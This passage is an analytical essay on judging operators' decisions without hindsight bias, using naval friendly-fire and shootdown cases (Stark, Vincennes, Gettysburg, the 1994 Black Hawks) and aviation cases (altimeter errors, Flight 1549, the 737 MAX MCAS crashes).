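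But the officer had options between shooting and doing nothing. Three days earlier the destroyer Coontz had met an Iraqi fighter, asked it to identify itself, turned to bring its weapons to bear, loaded a missile and armed its decoys. The fighter never turned towards the ship. These steps had little downside, so they were worth taking even if an attack was unlikely. The Stark's crew armed their decoys and radioed the pilot only after he had fired.

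It is easy to draw the wrong rule from either ship, as this table shows.

| Rule | Applied on the Stark | Applied on the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at an unidentified or military aircraft that keeps approaching | Might have prevented the attack | Destroys the airliner |
| Hold fire until an attack is certain | 37 sailors die | Flight 655 reaches Dubai |
| Fire when the aircraft's radar locks on to the ship | Allows firing five minutes before the first missile launch | Flight 655 reaches Dubai |

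The last rule would have worked in both cases, because the Iraqi fighter's radar locked on to the Stark and the Vincennes detected no radar signals from the airliner. But it could fail against a different attacker. Fogarty noted that F-14s could fly with their radar off and that Iran had television-guided missiles, which do not need a radar lock. Anyone who knows how two cases ended can find a rule that fits both, so this rule also needs testing on encounters in which nothing happened.

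After the attack on the Stark, the navy told its commanders that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fogarty listed the attack among the reasons for Rogers's decision to fire on the airliner.

The navy also treated the two captains differently. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that Brindel and his weapons officer received reprimands and would leave the service. Rogers received a medal at the end of his tour. Other officers could have concluded that firing too late was worse for their careers than firing too soon.

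A 1987 column in the Los Angeles Times defended Brindel by quoting the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who wrote that a critic must ignore whatever a commander "could not or did not know, especially the outcome". This defence excuses too much. Brindel did not know that the Iraqi aircraft had turned towards his ship, but he knew it was approaching and could have stayed to watch it.

### The case against Captain Rogers

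The strongest criticism of Rogers concerns what he did before the airliner took off. According to Cox, he moved the Vincennes about 50 miles from its assigned station towards the Strait of Hormuz, and the commander of the destroyer squadron countermanded the move. In Fogarty's report, the same commander ordered the ship north that morning, so he may have changed his mind. When the helicopter's crew reported that they were under fire, Rogers turned back at full speed and entered Iranian territorial waters, against standing orders. The speedboats had fired about ten rounds ahead of the helicopter, probably as a warning, and were not attacking merchant ships at the time. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who gave Rogers permission to fire on the speedboats, did not know that the Vincennes was in Iranian waters.

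Commander David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, also thought Rogers had been too aggressive. In an article quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, he said of the Vincennes that restraint was "not her long suit" and that other officers had nicknamed the ship "Robo Cruiser". He thought its crew wanted to show what Aegis could do. He published this in 1989, after the shootdown, so hindsight may have influenced how he remembered the ship's behaviour. The countermanded move and the standing orders are better evidence, because they show what Rogers's superiors wanted before anything went wrong.

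Fogarty and Crowe, however, held that the Iranians had started the surface battle and that some of the boats had turned towards the American ships. Fogarty also credited Rogers with restraint for not firing at the aircraft sooner. Even if Rogers was too aggressive towards the boats, he may have been careful in deciding when to fire at the aircraft.

Rogers could not have foreseen that this airliner would take off late and fly over the battle. But he had discussed the complicated airline traffic with Less several times and knew that airliners used Bandar Abbas. He therefore had reason to expect that a battle so close to the airport might leave him little time to identify an airliner. It is fair to criticise his decision to pursue the boats on that ground, though Fogarty's evidence about the air engagement is too limited to establish how large a risk Rogers should have expected.

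### Choices before the last three minutes

The crew could have prepared better for airliners. Shuger, a former naval officer who had served in the Gulf, points out in *Why did the Navy shoot down 290 civilians?* that nobody had put the airline schedule on the ship's status boards or in its computers, so a crewman had to search through hundreds of pages while the aircraft approached. Fogarty's report says that officers reviewed the schedules regularly, but that was not enough if nobody could find a flight quickly. The airliner was already 23 minutes late when the Vincennes opened fire on the boats. A crewman with the schedule in front of him could have noted that it might still be on its way.

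Rogers had also rearranged his team, moving his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him and giving that officer's usual post to someone less experienced. The officer he moved also had to radio headquarters, which Fogarty thought made it harder for that officer to assess the aircraft independently. Crist accepted that Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen the problem, because the arrangement had worked in exercises.

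The designers of Aegis had more time than anyone on the ship to prevent such mistakes. The large screens that the captain and his advisers used did not show altitude, and the IFF equipment did not automatically follow an aircraft after an operator selected it. Fogarty recommended changes to both, and Crowe suggested showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. It is unclear whether the designers had reason to make these changes before 1988, because this was one of the first times a crew had used Aegis in battle.

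Crowe put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. Like the other criticisms, this one has to be judged by what people knew at the time. The control tower at Bandar Abbas did not warn the pilot, but Fogarty's published findings do not show that the controllers knew about the fight.

Carlson could have helped even in the last minutes. His ship, the Sides, was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and was not in the gunfight, and its radar showed the aircraft climbing. Some of his crew thought it was a regular airline flight and say they told an officer, but the officer did not remember hearing this. According to a later U.S. Naval Institute article, specialists on the Sides identified the aircraft's civil code at almost the same moment the Vincennes fired.

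Carlson judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his own ship, a reason that applied less to the Vincennes. According to Cox, Carlson kept this judgment to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave Rogers a better picture. Carlson later wrote that he had wondered aloud in disbelief when the Vincennes announced that it would fire, but had not thought to push for another IFF check.

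## Who had the information that would have stopped the Gettysburg from firing?

Commander Carlson judged the Iranian airliner correctly but kept his judgment to himself. Something similar happened in an American carrier group in 2024, but this time more people had useful information. Early on 22 December, the cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement attacking ships from Yemen. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second missed another jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

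The navy released its investigation in December 2025, after blacking out names and many of the conclusions. In the official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up, insistently if necessary, when a colleague seems to be making a mistake, so the navy thinks somebody knew enough to object.

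### What each person knew

The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence. A few hours earlier the Truman had launched its first strikes on Yemen, and the Houthis had responded sooner than the crews expected. The group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, and there were reports of more drones in the air, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. The crew had good reason to expect another missile.

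The cruiser had several ways to recognise friendly jets, but most of them were unreliable that night. Crew members described frequent faults in the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16, a data link through which each aircraft broadcasts its position and identity, had been deteriorating for weeks. Air Force Times reports that the link went down for about three hours that evening and came back about two hours before the shooting. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and an early-warning aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

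A crew that knew the flight plan well might have coped with poor equipment. But the Gettysburg's crew had taken no part in planning the strikes, and its watch team did not understand when the jets would return. The ship had operated with its group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Before the deployment, a shortage of tankers to refuel the ships had cut a ten-day group exercise to two days.

The table shows what different people knew, based on these accounts of the investigation. Times are in GMT, three hours behind local time.

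| Who | What they knew | What they did not know | When they could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain | Commanders had given strike jets the new task of defending the group, so more friendly aircraft than planned were in the air | That the two contacts were friendly jets | Until he fired, at 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. |
| The cruiser's watch team | Two contacts marked "unknown" were approaching | That IFF was failing and that some jets had not yet landed | Until the captain fired |
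| The carrier group's staff | From 11:25, that a supposed missile carried friendly markings | What exactly the cruiser was shooting at | From 11:25 |
| The jets' crews | That they were friendly and about to land | That the cruiser had taken them for missiles | Only after the first launch |

The crew of the first jet saw the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was chasing a drone. They had no reason to protest until it turned towards them.

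The ship is harder to excuse for the watch team's ignorance. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just taken over, and nobody had made sure its members knew about the IFF fault. They also believed all the friendly aircraft had landed.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three cruisers of the same kind, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, about nine months before the navy released its report. He writes that one operator on the Gettysburg received a friendly IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage. Another recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the computer system. On the carrier, a woman announced on the air-defence radio circuit that the aircraft was friendly, but she did not persist and nobody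 reacted.

Eyer did not name his sources, so these details are less certain than the investigators' findings. If he is right, at least three people had identified the jet before the captain fired. The investigators found more generally that people on watch across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting, as Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports.

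A finding that the group had enough information to prevent the firing can be true even if no single person did. One sailor may know that IFF is failing, another that two jets are still in the air, and a third that the captain is about to fire. Anyone who knew all three things would warn the captain. An investigator who has read everyone's logs knows all three, and can easily forget that nobody did that night.

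### Could the captain have held fire?

Holding fire would have saved the first jet and removed the danger to the second. The captain, Justin Hodges, had the authority to do it, and it required no special skill. Whether he had enough reason to do it depends on how likely the contacts were to be missiles.

The stakes favoured firing much more than they do when the aircraft may be an airliner. Suppose that a missile would kill 37 people, the number who died on the Stark, if nobody shot it down, and that firing at a jet would kill its crew of two. Firing then kills fewer people on average whenever the chance of a missile is above 2/39, or about 5%. The threshold in the invented airliner case above was 74%. If other defences would stop four missiles out of five, the threshold for the Gettysburg rises to about 21%, which is still low.

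The IFF fault matters because it changes what a missing reply means. Suppose that while jets are returning to the carrier, only one unknown contact in 100 is a missile, and that a missile never sends a friendly reply. The chance of a missile after a contact fails to reply depends on how often the equipment misses a friendly jet:

| State of the IFF equipment | Effect of a missing reply on the odds of a missile | Chance that the contact is a missile |
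|---|---|---|
| Working: misses 2% of friendly jets | Multiplies them by 50 | 34% |
| Faulty: misses 50% of friendly jets | Doubles them | 2% |

The captain should fire on either threshold if the equipment is working, but hold fire if it is faulty. The fault was therefore as important as anything on the radar screen, but the people watching the screen did not know about it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators criticised crew members for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. That criticism is fair for anyone who knew about the faults, but the new shift thought the system was working and had no particular reason to distrust it.

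The belief that all the jets had landed was even more damaging, because it implied that an unknown aircraft approaching the carrier was very unlikely to be one of the carrier's own. The crew could have checked this belief by asking the carrier how many of its aircraft were still out. They could have asked before the contacts appeared, when a delay would not have exposed the ship to a missile. A critic can single out this check without relying on hindsight, because the crew needed the answer on any night when they might have to fire at unknown contacts near the carrier.

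Hodges told investigators that the new orders for the strike jets had surprised him, and he had called his superiors to express concern. He therefore knew the flights were not going to plan. If his team told him that every jet was back, he may have had no reason to doubt them when he fired, but he had reason to make sure earlier that someone was keeping count.

### Could the carrier's staff have stopped the second shot?

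An order from the carrier to hold fire would have had to come from different people, in much less time. The admiral commanding the group let his subordinates act on their own initiative and stepped in only to stop them, a practice the navy calls "command by negation". The Gettysburg was therefore free to fire if the carrier's staff said nothing.

The staff's first sign of a mistake came at 11:25, when the group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a contact that others had identified as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, who supervised the fighting for the admiral, gave no order to stop.

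Air Force Times gives these times only to the minute and puts the launches between 11:25 and 11:26. TWZ reports that the second jet was about a minute behind the first, so the cruiser probably fired once at 11:25 and once at 11:26. This timing allows a rough estimate of what an order could still have achieved.

| Aircraft | Time from the first sign to the launch | What an order could have done |
|---|---|---|
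| First jet | Less than a minute, if the sign came first at all | Almost certainly nothing |
| Second jet | Between one second and almost two minutes | Possibly prevented the launch |
| Third jet, which the cruiser tracked | The cruiser never fired | Removed the danger sooner |

If the lawyer's observation and the second launch were each equally likely to have happened at any point in its minute, there is a 7/8 chance that at least 30 seconds separated them. In that time, the lawyer had to tell the watch captain, who had to understand what it meant and give the order to cease fire. The cruiser's crew then had to hear the order. They might not have, because TWZ reports that they ignored or did not hear other such calls.

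In American air-defence terminology, "cease fire" allows missiles already in flight to continue, while "hold fire" means crews must stop them from hitting if technically possible. A prompt "hold fire" might therefore have helped the second jet even after the launch.

The investigators found that the admiral should have stopped the cruiser from firing at the second jet. He might have managed it if everyone had reacted quickly, but he did not have the whole five minutes to do so, because the missile had been launched by 11:27 at the latest.

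The rest of the delay still counts against the watch captain, even though the cruiser fired no more missiles. He had a strong reason to give the order at 11:28, because nobody on the staff could be sure that the cruiser had finished firing, and it was tracking a third friendly jet. A critic who counted only the part of the delay that made a difference would be excusing him because of the outcome.

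If Eyer's account is correct, the woman on the carrier identified the jets and spoke up before the launch, and a more insistent warning might have saved both jets. But she had a strong reason to insist only if she realised the cruiser was about to fire. According to Business Insider, a helicopter crew that saw the missile told investigators there had been no warning before the shot.

### Hindsight or negligence?

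The investigators blamed Hodges most. They wrote that his decision was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. They also wrote that earlier actions and decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. They found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it.

Published quotations of the final verdict differ by one word. TWZ has "neither responsible nor prudent", while The Aviationist, Task & Purpose, The Washington Times, Breaking Defense and the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* have "reasonable" instead of "responsible". "Reasonable" is probably correct, since five outlets agree on it. The difference matters because "reasonable" implies a comparison with what another competent captain would have done with the same information, which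 is also the comparison courts usually make.

There is a good case that the verdict relies on hindsight. Information could be "available" to Hodges because it had reached him, because he could have got it by asking, or only because it existed somewhere on his ship. A friendly reply on one operator's screen was available in the last sense. But it could not have guided his decision if nobody told him about it and he had no reason to ask that operator. The investigators' own finding that his team could not help him suggests that much of the "totality" never reached him.

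The verdict also combines, in one sentence, two claims that need different evidence. One is that the decision was unreasonable, and the other is that it "could have been prevented by action at multiple levels". The second claim is probably true, but it does not show that Hodges acted unreasonably. Eyer makes the opposite mistake when he calls the shooting "inevitable" because so many computer faults coincided. But he also writes that the ship might have avoided it by following its own procedures.

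The case for negligence depends mainly on what happened before that night. According to TWZ, the investigators also cited the condition of the ship's equipment and the watch team's poor proficiency, and concluded that Hodges had been able to understand and mitigate both. IFF and Link 16 had been failing for weeks. A captain in charge of a group's air defence has every reason to find out whether his ship can recognise friendly aircraft, and to make sure each new shift knows if it cannot. If nobody reported the faults to him, he could have asked, as the Nuremberg judges expected of a commander who received plainly inadequate reports.

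An inspector could have made this criticism without hindsight. If he had visited the Gettysburg on 20 December, before anyone had fired at a friendly jet, and found operators starting their shifts without knowing that IFF was unreliable, he would have called it a serious failing. It is much less clear that an observer standing beside Hodges at 11:25, with only the information Hodges had, would have told him to hold fire. The finding of negligence is therefore more convincing about how he prepared his ship than about his decision to fire. The conclusions the navy blacked out may contain better evidence about that decision.

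The investigators' verdict does not look like simple outcome bias. Business Insider quotes them as condemning "the decisions to shoot", in the plural, so they blamed Hodges for the missile that missed as well as the one that hit. But they already knew both targets were friendly, so hindsight bias could still have made the jets seem easier to recognise than they were.

Hodges left the ship in January 2025. The Washington Times reports that he had completed a standard two-year tour, so his departure is not evidence that the navy punished him.

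### Why nobody spoke up over Iraq

Having more time does not guarantee that someone will intervene. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, where the US and its allies were enforcing a no-fly zone. All 26 people aboard the helicopters died. An AWACS, a radar aircraft with a crew of 19, was responsible for controlling the aircraft in the area and warning them of danger.

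The lead fighter pilot first reported a radar contact about eight minutes before the shooting. A controller on the AWACS replied that he saw nothing there. The helicopters failed one IFF check because their crews were using a code meant for flights outside the zone, and nobody had told them to change it. The fighter pilots then flew past and mistook the Black Hawks for Soviet-built Hind helicopters, which Iraq used.

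The AWACS crew had much better information than the pilots. One of the controllers had spoken to the helicopter crews that morning, and the AWACS screens had shown the helicopters as friendly for part of their flight. Yet nobody told the pilots that American helicopters were nearby, even after the lead pilot reported that he had identified two Hinds.

Scott Snook, an American army officer and scholar of organisations, tried to explain this silence in *Friendly Fire* (2000). The AWACS crew was a new team that had not yet learned to work together. One controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and another handled those inside it. The first kept the helicopters on his radio frequency after they had entered, so neither controller clearly had charge of them. Several supervisors were also watching, and each could assume that someone else was dealing with the problem.

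Snook compared this to experiments in which people were less likely to help a stranger in trouble when others were present. If, for example, each of 19 people independently has a 10% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or about 86%. If the presence of the others lowers each person's chance to 1%, the figure falls to about 17%. In that case, one person with a clear duty to speak and a 50% chance of doing so would be a better safeguard than all 19.

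He also described "practical drift", in which units gradually replaced written procedures with habits that suited their own work over three years of operations. Controllers had come to treat army helicopters as largely outside their responsibility, while the fighter pilots still relied on the controllers to know about every friendly aircraft. This explanation relies on *local rationality*, the idea that people's actions usually make sense given their knowledge, goals and attention at the time.

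Snook's account makes the silence easier to understand, but it does not settle who was to blame. Habits can make sense to the people who share them and still be careless, especially if their job is to prevent this kind of mistake. A military court acquitted Captain Jim Wang, the only AWACS officer to stand trial, because prosecutors did not prove a crime. The crew may still have done its job badly. Drift is also easier to see after an accident, so an investigator would need to know how many other units had drifted as far without shooting anyone down.

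The Gettysburg's group had some of the same weaknesses. Its members had spent little time together, several people could have objected, and those who knew something useful could assume that the cruiser's crew knew it too. But lack of time is a weaker excuse for the AWACS crew's silence, because they had about eight minutes from the first report, while the carrier's staff had at most two minutes between the first sign of error and the second launch.

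It is too early to say whether any of this applies to the American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly.

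### What the navy knew

Information about the Gettysburg's weaknesses was also available to commanders far above the ship. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the group. He wrote this after the shooting, when the separate problems were easy to add up. But before the Gettysburg entered the Red Sea, he could have found out that a joint exercise planned for ten days had lasted only two, and that the cruiser and the carrier had often been apart since then. However, delaying the cruiser's return for more training would have left the carrier with less protection against real missiles.

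The navy's engineers may have had more time to act than anyone. A senior officer told reporters that the problem connecting IFF to the ships' combat systems also affected other ships, and the navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in those systems. More than 30 of its surface warships had fought in the region, so many crews may have worked with similar faults without shooting down a friendly jet. That record could have made the faults look less dangerous than they were.

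Eyer writes that engineers had known since 2021 about the fault that delayed reports of radar emissions, and that they delivered the Gettysburg's software without telling the crew about this and other defects. He accepts that all such software has faults and that most are trivial. A busy crew would have had little use for a list of every fault. But even without foreseeing this shooting, the engineers could have seen that a fault in identifying friendly aircraft was among the most important to report, and warning the crews would have taken very little effort.

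## Could pilots and supervisors of automated systems have intervened in time?

The Gettysburg's crew relied on equipment to know what was in the air, and pilots and other operators of automatic systems rely on their instruments in the same way. After an accident, investigators can usually point to a dial that the operator misread or a switch that would have stopped the machine. Whether the operator could have acted in time depends on how soon they could have known that they needed to.

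### The thousand-foot mistake

Investigators who blamed pilots for military crashes in the 1940s had established that the necessary data were in the cockpit. Fitts and Jones (1947), in *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display*, asked how pilots came to misread such data. They collected 270 anonymous accounts from pilots who had made errors in reading instruments and signals or had watched someone else make them. Thirty-six pilots described misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet, the most common single mistake.

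The altimeter had to show heights up to about 40,000 feet in steps of 20 feet, or about 2,000 steps, on a dial less than three inches across, so it had three hands, for hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands of feet. A pilot could read the hundreds correctly and still misjudge the thousands, usually believing he was higher than he was. One B-29 pilot practising night landings flew his approach 1,000 feet too low and hit an open field short of the runway, but bounced back into the air and landed safely.

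A newer kind of airspeed dial had a single pointer and showed the hundreds on a disc behind a small window. The disc turned continuously, so two numbers were often partly visible at once. The pilot of a climbing B-17 glanced at such a dial, misread 190 miles per hour as 90, and needlessly pushed the nose down hard to avoid a stall.

First pilots made 125 of the 270 instrument-reading errors and cadets made 48, which shows that experienced pilots also misread instruments. The figures do not show which group was more prone to error, because nobody knows how many hours each had flown. Fitts and Jones also collected 460 errors in operating the controls, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022).

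Fitts and Jones assumed from the start of their instrument study that design causes many so-called pilot errors, and they asked only about mistakes, so they could not say how often pilots read the same dials correctly. Still, carelessness alone would not explain why so many pilots misread their height by exactly 1,000 feet. A critic who says the altimeter showed the right height therefore also needs to ask how likely a competent pilot was to read it correctly at a glance, perhaps at night.

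### Thirty-five seconds over New York

In January 2009, geese flew into both engines of a US Airways Airbus A320 that had just taken off from LaGuardia Airport, and the engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates air accidents, had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator to find out whether he could have reached a runway, and published the results in 2010.

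| What the simulator pilots tried | Usable attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| Turning at once for LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Turning at once for LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Turning at once for Teterboro Airport, New Jersey | 2 | 1 |
| Turning for LaGuardia, runway 13, after 35 seconds | 1 | 0 |

Pilots who turned immediately landed safely in 8 of 15 attempts. CBS News reported this under the headline "Sully Could Have Made it Back to LaGuardia", although its story said the river was the better choice. Airbus also called a return "technically feasible" but defended the captain's decision, according to MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010).

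The 35 seconds represent the time a real crew needs to recognise how much thrust they have lost and decide what to do. The simulator pilots didn't need this time because the investigators had fully briefed them on the manoeuvre. They knew that both engines were about to fail and that they had to head for an airport. Sullenberger had to work this out while flying the aircraft.

He and his first officer also did not know whether the engines would restart. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight them, which was useless because the engines were still burning fuel and the damage was mechanical. No instrument on the aircraft could have shown him this. The checklist he was following was meant for failures above 20,000 feet, where a crew has much more time, and the aircraft never got much above 3,000.

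A single delayed attempt is weak evidence, because a delayed return with an even chance of success would still fail half the time. But arithmetic also suggests that the 35-second delay was serious. At about 200 knots, an aircraft covers nearly two nautical miles in that time, and LaGuardia's nearest runway was about 4.5 miles away when the birds struck. At the average descent rate given in the checklist, the aircraft would also lose over 900 feet, nearly a third of the greatest height it reached.

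The 35 seconds does not seem generous either. Sullenberger first told controllers that he might end up in the Hudson about a minute after the bird strike, and he ruled out Teterboro more than a minute after that.

Returning would have been risky even with an immediate turn. A failed attempt could have brought the aircraft down on Manhattan, and Sullenberger called turning back an "irrevocable choice" because it would have left him nowhere else to land. If a failed return killed everyone on board, a success rate of 8 in 15 would save 53% of them on average. On that assumption, the river was the better choice if he could expect more than 53% to survive a landing there, even without counting people on the ground.

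That was a reasonable hope but far from certain. In 11 of 12 simulated water landings, the aircraft came down more steeply than engineers had assumed when they certified it for ditching. The real aircraft did too, and water came in at the back. Ferries happened to be close by, and the first reached the passengers four minutes after the landing.

Because everyone on board survived, the decision to ditch looks more obviously right than it was. If twenty passengers had drowned, the same simulator results would probably have been used as evidence against the captain. The NTSB's conclusion that ditching gave the best chance of survival would have been just as sound, because it relies on the aircraft's position and the failure of the simulator attempt made after a delay.

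### A switch that worked once

Sullenberger had no way to restore his engines. The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019 had switches that could stop the software from pushing their aircraft towards the ground, so their deaths are harder to explain.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up further when it was already pointing steeply into the oncoming air. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle seemed too high while pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

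A pilot could stop or reverse MCAS's movement of the stabiliser with trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switches. Two cutout switches disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor, and the pilots then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

Three crews faced a faulty sensor that set off MCAS.

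| | Lion Air 043, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots in the cockpit | Three | Two | Two |
| Had Boeing issued instructions for this fault? | No | No | Yes |
| Cutout switches | Used | Not used | Used, then apparently switched back |
| Result | Landed safely | 189 people died | 157 people died |

The two Lion Air flights used the same aircraft on consecutive days, so they are close to a natural experiment. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes both. Just after take-off on the first flight, the control column began to shake, which is normally a stall warning, and the captain's speed and altitude displays disagreed with the first officer's. The captain decided his displays were wrong and handed the controls to the first officer, which left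 him free to look for the cause.

As the captain reached for a checklist, an off-duty pilot in the spare seat told him that the aircraft was diving. After MCAS had moved the stabiliser three times, the first officer complained that the column was too heavy to hold. The captain concluded that they had a "runaway stabiliser", a fault for which pilots memorise a procedure, and used the cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser's motor. A few minutes later he turned it back on, and the nose-down movements returned almost at once. He turned it off again and flew on to Jakarta, with the column shaking all the way.

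The crew needed three minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. Boeing had followed guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that pilots would respond within three seconds. These times measure slightly different things. Both Lion Air crews pulled back on the column within two or three seconds of the first movement, but they were reacting to how heavy it felt and had not yet worked out why.

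### Why the next crew did not use it

The captain of Lion Air 610 kept flying the aircraft himself and told his first officer to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not know them and took about four minutes to find the checklist. This was a failure of training or skill, and his records showed earlier trouble with such procedures.

A faster first officer might not have learned much from that checklist. Pilots using it were supposed to distrust an airspeed display that was wrong by more than 20 knots, but the two pilots' displays differed by only about 15. Pilots were also supposed to make the comparison once the aircraft was stable, which was impossible while MCAS kept moving the stabiliser.

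MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the captain corrected it each time with his trim switches. He then gave the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The first time MCAS activated after the handover, it moved the trim setting from 5.4 to 3.4 units, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. He eventually pulled on the column with 103 pounds of force, but the aircraft still descended.

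The cutout switches took a second to use, this crew had several minutes, and another crew with the same kind of training had thought of them the day before. Using the switches therefore met several of the conditions for an available action. But the earlier crew had a third pilot who only had to watch, and its captain was not flying. The symptoms were also misleading. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway from continuous nose-down movement, while MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to ten seconds, stopped, and started again after the pilot's correction. Pilots knew almost nothing about MCAS before this crash, so they had no reason to expect that pattern.

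The first crew's success therefore shows that a crew could work out the answer, but one success in two attempts is weak evidence that most ordinary crews would have done so, especially since the successful crew had extra help.

### Why the switches did not save the Ethiopian aircraft

After the first crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual describing the fault and telling pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. Regulators around the world told airlines to give pilots these instructions but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

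The Ethiopian captain only partly corrected the first nose-down movement. He fully countered the second, but the aircraft was still out of balance when the crew used the cutout switches. This stopped MCAS but also disconnected the motor that could most easily have reversed its effects. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the first officer tried the manual wheel but could not turn it because it needed too much force. The engines were still at take-off power, and the wheel becomes harder to turn as an aircraft goes faster.

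Both pilots had to pull on their columns to keep the nose up. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder registered two electric corrections, which suggests someone had switched the motor back on. The corrections were far too short. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft dived.

The cutout switches would probably have saved the aircraft if the crew had first used the electric motor to bring it back into balance, and had also reduced power. Critics who say only that the crew "should have used the cutout switches" overlook that they did use them. The crew needed to carry out the right sequence of actions quickly while alarms were sounding, and they had read about that sequence but had not practised it.

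Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the crew for this. *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (AviationPros, 2023) reports that Ethiopian investigators called the dive "unrecoverable" and blamed Boeing alone, a conclusion their American and French colleagues harshly criticised. The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures properly. The aircraft may well have been recoverable this way, but to fault the pilots, the NTSB would also need to show that competent pilots with the same written instructions would usually have recovered it.

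### What Boeing had assumed

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) found that Boeing had assumed pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, correct it immediately, and follow the memorised procedure if necessary. The pilots' responses differed across the three flights, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing had tested its assumptions with pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the stabiliser. It left out the other effects of a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which also makes the control column shake and sets off warnings that the speed and altitude displays disagree. Its test pilots therefore faced one clear symptom, while the pilots on the three flights had to choose between several alarms that pointed to different checklists.

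An assumption about pilots can greatly change a design's estimated safety. Suppose a sensor fails on one flight in 100,000. If pilots mishandle the failure one time in 1,000, it causes one crash in 100 million flights. If they mishandle it half the time, it causes one crash in 200,000 flights, which is 500 times as many, even though the sensor is equally reliable.

Boeing expected pilots to cope with an unwanted MCAS activation, so it rated one as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". KNKT points out that under this rating Boeing did not have to do the more rigorous analyses that could have exposed the danger of relying on a single sensor.

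The criticism that Boeing should have simulated the other alarms is easy to make after two crashes, so it also needs evidence from before them, and there is some. The alarms follow directly from a bad sensor reading, and Boeing already had pilots in a simulator. A joint study by the FAA and the industry concluded in 2002 that manufacturers needed better ways to predict how crews respond to failures. During development, Boeing's pilots and engineers discussed repeated activations of MCAS but decided that these were no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to correct each movement fully.

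FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond promptly, so the regulator shares the responsibility. The findings do not clear the pilots either. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt stressed that the 2019 report did not analyse their actions.

### The Patriot's minute

Operators of automated weapons can have even less time. The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer tracks objects on radar, classifies them and recommends or carries out an attack. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three people aboard.

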